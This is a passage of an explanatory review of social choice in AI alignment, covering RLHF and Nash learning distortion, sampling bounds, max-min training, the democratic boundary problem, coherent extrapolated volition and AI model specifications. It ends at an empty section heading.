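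Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to whole policies. The developer trains a language model to produce outputs that people would prefer at least half the time to those of any alternative policy. In practice, the developer does this by repeatedly comparing the model's outputs with those of its earlier versions. The method does not reduce people's preferences to a single score for each output.

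The table compares the two methods without the penalty for moving away from the base model. The figures follow from the formulas that Gölz and colleagues prove.

| β | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst-case distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit on the distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

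The true worst case for RLHF is higher than the figure for Nash learning, and for large β it is at least about β. Gölz and colleagues point out that this also affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices, so a lower-ranked model could serve the average user much better than the top-ranked one.

With the penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three outputs. Most people like C best, and nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the base model almost never produces it and the penalty keeps training from changing that much. This effectively leaves A, which most people find slightly useful, and B, which only a tiny minority wants. Both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of the minority. B therefore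 gets a higher score than A, and RLHF makes the model produce B almost all the time. The case depends on annotators comparing outputs very unlike those of the base model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons use the base model's own outputs.

Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but it can still give a worse result in a particular case. When the majority values the turbines at 0.9, RLHF recommends the turbines and Nash learning recommends coal, which is worse on average.

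A guarantee about the whole population may also allow poor results for a particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this with a method that gives different answers to different users. The method achieves the best possible guarantee for every group on a list at the same time, even if the groups overlap, but the developer must write the list before training. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Giving different answers suits a chatbot that recommends coffee, but it cannot help with the dam, because everyone in the valley has to live with the same plan.

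### One comparison or two

A developer may want to maximise the product of people's utilities, or protect the worst off, instead of maximising the total. Either aim requires knowing how utilities vary between people, which the developer can't learn from one comparison per person. If people split evenly between two options, they could all be indifferent, or half could strongly prefer one option and half the other.

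Ge and colleagues study how many comparisons a developer needs from each person. In their model, each output is a list of numerical features, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. With one comparison per person, the developer can find the output with the highest total welfare but cannot learn how much utilities vary among people. The developer can recover the whole distribution of people's weights with two comparisons per person, or with one if people answer only when their preference is strong.

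Suppose 30 per cent of annotators object to flooding the farmland and 30 per cent object to moving the village. Asking each annotator for both comparisons, and linking their answers, shows whether one group objects to both or two groups object to one thing each. The difference matters to anyone who wants to avoid placing every burden on the same people. Many datasets do not record which annotator gave which answer, so developers who use them lose this information.

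The finding about total welfare is compatible with the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved because it rests on stronger assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude, so nobody can have stronger preferences overall than anyone else. This resembles the common scale of relative utilitarianism. They also assume that the developer can find pairs of outputs that differ in any chosen combination of features. Without such assumptions, a small group with intense preferences can look the same as a large group with weak ones.

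### Measuring a model by its effects on people

A developer who learns each person's preferences must still decide how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers a common framework for comparing ways to do this. It too assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features.

Suppose the features are cheap power and farmland. A model's impact is how much more or less of each feature its decisions deliver, on average, than coin tosses would. If a model delivers 0.2 more units of power and 0.1 fewer units of farmland, a resident with weights of 3 for power and 1 for farmland gains 0.5. Another resident, with weights of 1 and 4, loses 0.2. Their total welfare rises by 0.3.

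The main theorem describes the set of impacts that some model can achieve. For a finite list of decisions, this set is a solid shape with flat sides, and each point inside it corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's parameters, apart from changes that affect no decision. Welfare is a weighted sum of the impacts, though it depends on the parameters in a complicated way. A designer can therefore use linear programming to find the impact with the highest total welfare, then work back to the model that produces it. Requiring a minimum level of welfare for everyone only cuts a flat slice off the shape.

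The paper uses this framework to look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Simply adding up reported utilities is not strategyproof because a resident can exaggerate. One strategyproof rule takes a separate vote on each decision and ignores how strongly people claim to feel. Another is the random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. A single model can match its average effects, at least approximately, by randomizing its choices in the right proportions. But when one person feels strongly and everyone else leans slightly the other way, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the possible welfare.

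A model trained with RLHF has the same impact as a system that picks a random annotator for each question and gives that annotator's answer, provided the training questions match those that users ask later. RLHF is strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, but if their choices are partly random, an annotator can gain by answering as though their preferences were stronger than they are.

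The paper tests the framework on four sets of real choices. The table shows how much of the maximum total welfare a random dictatorship loses when everyone is equally likely to be selected. The majority margin is the average gap between the larger and smaller sides, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
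| Responses of language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems (whom a car should spare) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The more people disagree, the more welfare is lost. RLHF would lose the same amounts if annotators always followed their preferences and all of them labelled every question equally often.

In the data on language models, which cover 2,387 annotators, RLHF, random dictatorship and even the policy with the highest total welfare all left some people worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare protected these people but lowered the average. Most of that drop came from a few people with unusual preferences, and removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. A designer who guarantees a minimum to everyone with standing therefore has a reason to exclude the people who most need it.

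The results depend on the assumption about weighted sums. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, and ignoring them reduced welfare by at most 4 per cent on any dataset. This supports the assumption for these features but cannot show whether people have concerns that the features leave out.

### The population in the notation

All of these results assume that annotators come from a fixed population. Halpern and colleagues write i ~ 𝒜 for an annotator i picked at random from a target population 𝒜. Gölz and colleagues represent the population as a probability distribution and treat each annotator as a new draw from it. Brodkey and colleagues state explicitly that each user comes from "a fixed population distribution". Ge and colleagues sample voters from an unknown but fixed distribution, and the impact framework needs a similar assumption to support conclusions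 about people outside the data.

P(y ≻ z) is the share of a single population that prefers y to z, and average utility is an average over that same population. If y is the dam and z is the turbines, the affected population includes the children of the new town under y but not under z. Neither the share nor the average has a definite value until somebody decides whether those children belong to 𝒜. Whether real annotators resemble the people a system affects is a separate question, since even a perfect sample must be drawn from a defined population.

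## Generalising from the people who were asked

Even after deciding who belongs to the population, a developer can rarely ask everyone in it. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise in three ways: from the outputs that annotators compared to new outputs, from the training questions to new questions, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users. Generalising from annotators to users is well understood as long as the developer can sample that population at random.

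### How many people to ask

Suppose the government wants to know what share of the affected population prefers the turbines to the coal plant. It draws n people at random and asks each of them. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the chance of the sample share missing the true share by ε or more is at most:

2 × e^(−2nε²)

To keep the error within 3 percentage points, with a 5 per cent chance of missing by more, the formula requires a sample of about 2,050 people. It contains no term for the size of the population, so 2,050 people are enough for a valley of 10,000 or a world of 8 billion, and the government need not know how many people there are. This is because a person drawn at random favours the turbines with a probability equal to the true share, whatever the population's size. Reducing the error to 1 point requires about 18,400 people.

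The bound also applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1. If people reported utilities on a common scale of this kind, a sample of 2,050 would estimate the average utility to within 0.03. The bound is much weaker for small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, and the estimate for that group could be off by about 0.3.

### People nobody can ask

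Now suppose that 70 per cent of those asked favour the turbines, but 40 per cent of the affected population cannot be reached. The supporters among the reachable people make up 42 per cent of the whole population. If none of the unreachable people agree with them, true support is 42 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 82 per cent. With support s among reachable people and an unreachable share u, the limits are:

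(1 − u) × s ≤ true support ≤ (1 − u) × s + u

The limits are always u apart, so surveying more of the reachable people does not narrow the gap. The table shows the limits when 70 per cent of reachable people are in favour.

| Unreachable share | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 63% | 73% |
| 40% | 42% | 82% |
| 90% | 7% | 97% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 99.7% |

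As the unreachable share approaches 100 per cent, the range approaches 0 to 100 per cent. With 70 per cent support in the survey, majority support in the whole population is certain only if fewer than about 29 per cent of people are unreachable. If half or more are unreachable, even a unanimous survey cannot establish a majority.

The dam could easily belong in the lower rows. If 1,000 people live in the valley today and 9,000 others will live there while the dam stands, 90 per cent of the affected population cannot be asked. Population size made no difference to random sampling, but it matters here because it determines u.

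A narrower range requires an assumption about the people who were not asked. If the government has reason to think that between 50 and 90 per cent of them would favour the turbines, total support lies between 62 and 78 per cent. The survey provides no evidence for such estimates, but proxies are one way to obtain them.

### Sampling questions as well as people

A chatbot answers far more questions than any annotator could consider. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) therefore treats both voters and issues as samples. In the simplest version, every issue has two possible answers and a weight reflecting its importance. The developer repeatedly draws an issue, with probability equal to its weight, and records which answer a randomly drawn person prefers. A system's score is the chance that its answer to a random issue matches a random person's preference. The developer can choose only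 among certain combinations of answers, such as those that some version of the language model would give.

Hoeffding's bound is not enough here because the developer chooses the system that fits the sample best. Suppose opinion is evenly split on each of 1,000 issues and the developer has one person's answer to each. A system that copies those answers matches the whole sample, but its true score is only 50 per cent.

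Qiu uses statistical learning theory to find how many answers the developer needs for every available system's score in the sample to be within ε of its true score, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

number of answers ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is an unspecified constant, and V, which measures how flexible the available systems are, is the largest number of issues on which they include every possible combination of answers. A developer with this many answers can choose the system that matches the most answers, a method Qiu calls majority vote. That system's true score will be within 2ε of the best available, since its score may be overestimated by up to ε and the best system's score may be underestimated by up to ε.

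The population can be infinite, but the required sample grows with V. A large language model can learn almost any combination of answers to a long list of questions, so V may be too large for the theorem to guarantee much. These models often generalise better in practice than such bounds suggest.

Collecting more data does not remove Arrow's problem. Qiu proves that when an issue has three or more outcomes and every combination of rankings is allowed, no rule based on samples can at once respect unanimous preferences, rank two outcomes independently of the others, and reliably settle on an order for any two outcomes on which the population is not evenly split.

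A second theorem covers cases where only some combinations are allowed. In Qiu's example, a jury thinks it unfair to punish a man who stole 5,000 dollars more harshly than one who stole 50,000. Moving a lighter sentence above a heavier one for the first man can never break this rule, but the reverse can. Qiu calls the lighter-first order for this man "privileged". The impossibility returns if the privileged orders on any issue form a cycle of three or more outcomes. If there is no such cycle, Qiu shows that at least one set of allowed combinations avoids the impossibility, but not that every such set does.

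The guarantees assume that answers are sampled independently and at random from the whole population, and that issues are sampled according to their importance. Unborn residents affected by the dam cannot be sampled, and a chatbot that matches public opinion on millions of minor questions can still be wrong about the dam unless somebody has given that question a large weight.

### Who the annotators are

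Real datasets are rarely close to a random sample of the people a model affects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors does not represent society's preferences. Two recent datasets were designed to be more representative.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants first answered a survey about their background and the behaviour they wanted from language models, then rated outputs in conversations that were often about values or cultural controversies. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a participant's profile, so a developer can compare groups and see which ratings came from the same person.

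*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger effort at Meta. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, sampled to represent each country by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday questions in a local language and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to reflect different values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or security against individual autonomy.

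Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers put the same questions to 21 language models and scored their answers on the same scales. In English, the models' answers almost always leaned towards secular reasoning and individual autonomy, and their scores aligned with only 41 per cent of people's preferences. On differences within a country, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) cites work by Santurkar and colleagues that compared the views of language models with those of 60 American demographic groups and found that many models were much closer to some groups than to others.

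A representative sample of people may therefore be of little use if the outputs they compare are too similar. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others a secular one. If the base model produces only secular replies, the annotators' choices cannot reveal this difference. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent. Standard training methods failed to learn traditional preferences from PRISM, even though 21 models had written its outputs.

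Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators from the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of outputs, and 44 per cent of the annotations include a written explanation.

These five countries have about 26 per cent of the world's people. Even if 70 per cent of their combined population favoured an output, worldwide support could be anywhere from about 18 to 92 per cent without some assumption about everyone else. Few published studies compare a deployed model's annotators with its users, and the users are only some of the people affected.

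### Training when group sizes are unknown

A developer may have data from several groups without knowing how large each group is in the affected population. Ordinary RLHF weights each group by its share of the comparisons, so whoever recruits the annotators also sets the weights. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) measured the effect with two groups of simulated annotators. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent, so the model's predictions for the minority were worse than chance.

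Their alternative applies the maximin rule to groups. The developer trains a separate reward model for each group, finds the group with the lowest expected score under the current policy, adjusts the policy in that group's favour, and repeats. If nobody has labelled the groups, the developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm then assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

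On one of three test sets, outputs from the max-min model beat those of the base model 57.5 per cent of the time by the larger group's standards and 60 per cent by the smaller group's. Ordinary RLHF with a ratio of ten to one scored 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. Across all three test sets, max-min training never lowered the larger group's win rate by more than about one percentage point, a difference too small to mean much with 50 test questions and an AI judge.

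The majority can lose much more when preferences conflict directly. In another of the paper's tests, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A single review can be both, but the valley can build only one plan. Suppose 95 per cent of people value coal at 1 and the turbines at 0.5, while the rest value coal at 0.4 and the turbines at 0.5. Max-min chooses the turbines, which lowers average utility from 0.97 to 0.5, and it would do the same if the second group were one person in a million. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They concede that the objective may be "overly conservative" and also explore a compromise between the worst group's results and the average.

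Although max-min ignores the size of a group, it needs enough data from each one. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film review test with smaller and smaller minorities, and found that the minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With fewer annotations, its reward model was too inaccurate. They propose using the whole dataset to learn the traits that groups share, and each group's own data only to decide how much weight that group gives each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent. A developer who knows which group is small could also recruit more annotators from it.

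Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do not use groups. They minimise the loss under the worst distribution of comparisons within a chosen distance of the training data. This method did better than standard DPO when they trained models on one set of simulated preferences and tested them on others. The protection requires more data. For a simple class of policies, they prove that the guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under Hoeffding's bound.

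The developer also has to choose the distance, but nobody knows how far future residents' preferences will be from those in the data. One version of the method, which measures distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, can change how much each observed comparison counts but cannot add a comparison that nobody made.

Another approach is to estimate the group sizes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that pairwise comparisons limit what these sizes can be, and uses these limits to train policies that reflect each group in proportion to its size. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of annotators preferred the turbines to coal and nobody preferred the dam to the turbines. So at most 40 per cent can rank the turbines first, nobody can rank the dam first, and the remaining 60 per cent must rank coal first. These shares are of the annotators and may differ from those in the affected population.

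The result of max-min training also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose the valley has equal numbers of young farmers, old farmers, young shopkeepers and old shopkeepers. The coal plant gives young people a utility of 0.9 and old people 0.1, because old people suffer more from the smoke. The dam gives farmers 0.2 and shopkeepers 0.7. If the developer groups people by occupation, the worst-off group averages 0.5 under coal and 0.2 under the dam, so coal wins. If the developer groups the same people by age, the worst-off group averages 0.1 under coal and 0.45 under the dam, so the dam wins.

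A developer who uses max-min still has to choose weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, under its assumptions, guaranteeing people a minimum level of welfare amounts to maximising a weighted sum with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below that level. The developer's choice of groups determines who can receive this extra weight. The method of Ramesh and colleagues protects against every mixture of the groups on its list, but people outside those groups have no weight in any mixture.

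## Deciding who is included

A random sample can represent a population only after somebody has defined that population, and max-min training protects only the groups the developer has listed. Democratic theorists face the same difficulty when they ask who should have a vote.

### The boundary problem

A referendum on the energy plan would raise the same problem as asking only the residents whether people downstream should have a say. A group needs members before it can vote on its own membership, and an earlier vote to choose those members would need voters too. In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Bowman (2022) uses "boundary problem" for the wider question of who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decisions.

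The political theorist Frederick Whelan denied in 1983 that any principle could settle who belongs to a democracy, and admitted that every democracy therefore rests on earlier, "inescapably undemocratic decisions" about its membership. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in a chapter of Bowman's volume, objects that this casts doubt on the legitimacy of everything a democracy enacts.

Most states use territory to decide who gets a vote. Goodin argues that this once made sense because people who live close together deal with each other often and in many ways, so an electorate of neighbours roughly matched the people whose interests were at stake. Now that people regularly affect others far away, the same reasoning supports giving some of those people a vote. Location is even less useful for deciding whose preferences a chatbot should count when it has users in most countries.

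### Everyone whom a decision affects

Goodin's case relies on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In 2007 he argued that the principle reaches much further than it first appears to. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
2. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins.
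3. Which option wins can depend on who votes.
4. So nobody can find out whom the decision affects before choosing the voters.
5. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any of the options could affect.
6. Somebody also decides which options to offer, so the electorate must include everyone whom any option that might have been on offer could affect.

Suppose 1,000 valley residents choose between the dam and the turbines, and 600 of them favour the dam. Another 500 people downstream would lose water under the dam and notice no difference under the turbines. If only the residents vote, the dam wins and harms 500 people who had no say. If all 1,500 vote, the turbines win by 900 to 600, and a third of the voters are unaffected by the result. In both cases, the people who vote are not exactly the people the decision affects. Including the people downstream because they have a stake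 in being spared the dam would mean counting them because of an option that lost the vote, which is already the wider principle in the fifth step.

Goodin accepted that the principle would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything, which many others see as a reason to reject it. In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also reported a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the joke, and Goodin thinks its logic clearly troubled him.

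The principle is also vague about what counts as an effect. The turbines would spoil the view for hikers, raise the price of land and take a customer from a foreign coal mine. If everyone affected in any of these ways gets an equal vote, a hiker has as much say as a family that would lose its house. One remedy is to give people votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. When there are two options, the one with the larger total benefit then always wins, so the rule for inclusion also determines the rule for aggregation. Gustaf Arrhenius reaches a related result in his chapter of the same volume. He imagines "guardian angels" who vote in the interests of future people, and finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare.

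Including too many people matters less for an AI that adds up welfare than for a state that counts votes. A hiker who barely cares about the view adds almost the same amount to the total for every plan, but in an election the hiker's vote could decide the result.

The decision affects the interests of a woman who will live below the dam in eighty years, so the principle includes her. The only problem is that there is no way to consult her. The principle is less clear about a child who will be born only if the government builds the dam. If never being born does not affect anyone, the child counts only if the government chooses the dam, so who gets a say again depends on the result, which itself depends on who gets a say. The fifth step avoids this circularity, but it gives a say to every child who might be born under any plan.

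Under the principle, whether the AI system that runs the grid is included depends only on whether it has interests. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg, in another chapter of the volume, argue that AI systems could join a democratic electorate if they met standards of both agency and patiency, roughly the ability to act as a participant and the ability to be harmed or benefited. They are unsure that any AI system ever will. The agency requirement makes sense for voters, but it seems too strict for inclusion in an aggregation rule, because most people would want a newborn's welfare to count even though it has no such agency.

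### Everyone subject to a decision

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a say in the rules that bind them. Suppose the government bans farming on the valley floor to prepare for the dam. Every resident must obey the ban, so every resident gets a vote. People downstream in a neighbouring country may lose their water, but they get no vote because they do not have to obey the ban. Vuko Andrić defends the principle by arguing that if democracy means self-government, the people who make the laws should be the people who live under them.

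Including everyone who is subject to a law seems to produce a shorter and more definite list, but the list depends on what "subject to" means. A tourist has to obey local laws for a week, and some states prosecute foreigners for acts committed abroad. Goodin and Arrhenius examine several ways to say who is subject to a law and reject them all. Goodin has argued elsewhere that the principle would also enlarge today's electorates considerably.

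Whether it covers future people depends on timing. People born eighty years from now are not subject to the farming ban today, but they will be if it is still in force. A defender can answer that they will be able to vote to repeal it by then. That answer works for the ban but not for the dam, because no later vote can restore farmland that has spent decades under water.

The principle can give opposite results for AI systems, depending on what "subject" means. Current laws mostly place duties on the companies that build and run such systems, so the grid's AI is not subject to anything in the legal sense. But if being subject means being under someone's control, the AI is more subject than any citizen, because its operators can retrain it or switch it off.

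David Miller criticises both principles. He divides the boundary problem into three questions: who takes part, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which decisions the group may make. Designers can also act on the third by limiting what an AI may decide. Leaving somebody off the AI's list does less harm if the AI only reports the costs of each plan than if it also commissions the dam.

### What coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates

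CEV instead starts with a simple group, all living humans, and lets an improved version of their judgment revise who is included.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Working out a volition may require more than correcting one mistaken belief. Suppose Fred also wants to kill Steve and says this would protect other people. A detailed model of his mind shows that he simply hates Steve, and that he sincerely hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

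Under CEV, the AI would build a model of each person and work out what that person would want after four kinds of change. They would know more, think faster, be more like the person they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together" with everyone else. The real people stay as they are. The AI would also keep track of three ways in which the result might be unreliable:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.
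- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, for example because it depends on choices the person has yet to make.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.

People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. Yudkowsky would have the AI act only where they cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. In Arbital's example, the AI would stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips but would not interfere with their pizza toppings. This standard differs from a majority vote, because a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

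In the valley, leaving things alone means the coal plant keeps running, so it is not a neutral choice. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky also worries that requiring so much agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first version with something better, and he reduces the rules to an optional part of the plan.

Arbital also considers a bargaining procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for disagreements between moral theories. Each party has limited influence and can use most of it on the issues it cares about most, so a small group of vegans could protect animals if other people cared little either way. Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in the version where the fallback, if the parties fail to agree, is to give complete control to one party picked at random. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad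 as the best outcome is good. The other 99 per cent then face a 1 per cent chance of −100 and a 99 per cent chance of at most +1, an expected value of −0.01 or less. They would do better to accept an outcome worth 0, neither good nor bad, and give the 1 per cent everything else they ask for. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out such a fallback.

### Why CEV starts with living humans

The 2004 paper proposes basing the first version on the people alive at the time and letting their extrapolated majority decide whether to make chimpanzees citizens. Besides the danger of making an error permanent, Arbital gives two reasons not to include animals from the start. Extrapolated animals might want something terrible, such as a world in which they rule over other suffering animals. And people who want animals protected should have to use up some of their own influence to achieve it, because others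 may not think it fair to build that result in.

Arbital concedes that the worries about permanent errors and strange preferences would equally justify programmers in extrapolating only their own preferences. The case for including only living humans therefore rests mainly on a political argument. Living humans can support or oppose an AI project, whereas animals and the dead cannot withdraw their support if the programmers leave them out. "Everyone now alive" is also a simple boundary that people who disagree about almost everything else might accept.

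Infants and members of uncontacted tribes cannot do so either, yet CEV includes them. Arbital's reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. But the second reason also supports including people born next year, who will live in that future too.

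A reader commenting on the article questions whether the boundary is obvious. A rich person might propose weights based on current influence, and a mother of many children might want future generations to be given weight. The reader adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, and so seem a poor way to secure their cooperation.

Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people turned out to be kind on reflection. The other 80 per cent might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create sentient beings and torture them. He declined to write protections into the first version because he expected to get some of them wrong. He proposed only an off switch and perhaps a "Last Judge", a person who would review the outcome and approve or reject it.

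Arbital later proposed a fuller check, in which the AI would extrapolate everyone and then check whether the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would accept the result. If not, the AI would try again without the extrapolated parts of people that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. This could protect the tortured beings, but only if the contributors turned out to care about them.

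### Including all sentient beings

Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* argues that sentient beings should not have to rely on human goodwill. Most people would reject an AI that extrapolated the values of only the chief executive of the company that built it, or of only men. On reflection, the executive or the men might come to care about everyone equally, but everyone else would lose badly if they did not. Moret thinks that extrapolating only the values of humans exposes animals and digital minds to the same danger.

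Defenders of CEV reply that, if animals and digital minds matter, humans would on reflection want the AI to protect them. Moret accepts that they might, but gives reasons to doubt it. People tend to care less about those who are unlike them, and animals differ from any human more than humans differ from one another. Humans also inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for small gains in taste. If men had treated everyone else that way, an AI that extrapolated only men's preferences would seem even more dangerous than it already does.

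Moret argues that these doubts matter because the possible harm is so large. Digital minds might be easy to copy, their suffering could continue without anyone's effort, and people could fail to notice it. Even a small chance that extrapolated humans would not care would then carry a risk of suffering on a vast scale. The argument shows only that relying on human concern is an avoidable risk, not that this concern will fail. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, describes losing confidence in the defenders' reply. A decade earlier he was reasonably sure that extrapolated human values would cover all sentient beings, but he no longer knows what to think.

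Moret's alternative, Sentientist CEV, includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Moret answers the worry that predators' extrapolated preferences might favor violence by arguing that their victims would have a say too, and that the desire to avoid extreme suffering is probably the strongest desire there is. Moret also rejects Arbital's appeal to simplicity, because extrapolating a single person would be simpler still.

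Moret's proposal includes future beings only once they exist. At each moment, the AI does what the beings alive at the time would want on reflection, and it consults any newcomers before acting again. Moret considered counting everyone who would exist after an action, but the AI could then score well by creating huge numbers of easily satisfied minds, whose wishes would outweigh everyone else's. Under the chosen rule, existing beings decide whether to create such minds, and Moret expects them to foresee the consequences.

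The rule protects newcomers from harms that the AI can still stop, such as torture inside a simulation, but protects them much less from harms that nobody can undo. If the beings alive today flood the valley, a child born fifty years later joins the extrapolation after the farmland is gone. The child's interests affected the choice only as far as those already alive cared about them. Moret objects to this same dependence in CEV.

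Moret also doubts that anyone should try Sentientist CEV in practice. A system that valued digital minds but failed to detect their suffering might create vast numbers of them, and one that accidentally reversed its goal would be even worse. People who prefer ordinary CEV might also react in ways that leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried it.

### Beings who may exist only if they have standing

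Posthumans are a hard case for both versions of CEV because they may never exist unless they have standing. Letting them join at birth does not help, since the dispute is over whether they should be born. Baum points out that an AI that gave them standing in advance could weigh their desire to exist against humanity's wishes. He also finds it ironic that some supporters of CEV want to extrapolate only humans while hoping that humanity will become posthuman.

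Advance standing has its own difficulty, because there is no limit to the kinds of posthuman that might exist or to the number of each kind. If the AI counts every possible posthuman's desire to exist, they will outweigh all living humans, and the same argument would apply to any other being someone could imagine. A designer who wants to include only some possible beings needs a view on whether a being that never exists has lost anything.

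### Whom AI companies ask their models to consider

Companies already answer part of the question of who is included in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI sets limits on a model's behaviour, developers give instructions within those limits, and users direct the model within those limits and the developers' instructions.

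Other people cannot give the model orders, but it is supposed to take them into account. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the Model Spec's five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", and that another, harm minimization, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others".

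The phrase "those affected" resembles the all-affected principle and is just as open-ended. Foreseeable consequences could include harm to someone born after the dam is built. Whether a cow or another AI system is included depends on whether it has interests, which the phrase leaves open.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also distinguishes those who can instruct the model from those whose interests it should consider. If Claude negotiates for a user, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also lists the welfare of non-human beings that matter morally among the things Claude should weigh.

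Considering people's interests is a weaker demand than maximising their total welfare. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone. That explanation predates the October revision, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Under such rules, a model helping the regional government plan the dam might warn it about people downstream or refuse to help with something dangerous, but it should not start working in favour of the turbines on their behalf.

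## Estimating what people who cannot be asked would want

A designer who gives future residents standing still needs a way to estimate what they would want, since a survey of today's residents cannot settle that. People can speak on behalf of future residents, language models can simulate them, or researchers can extrapolate from past changes in values.

### People who speak for later generations

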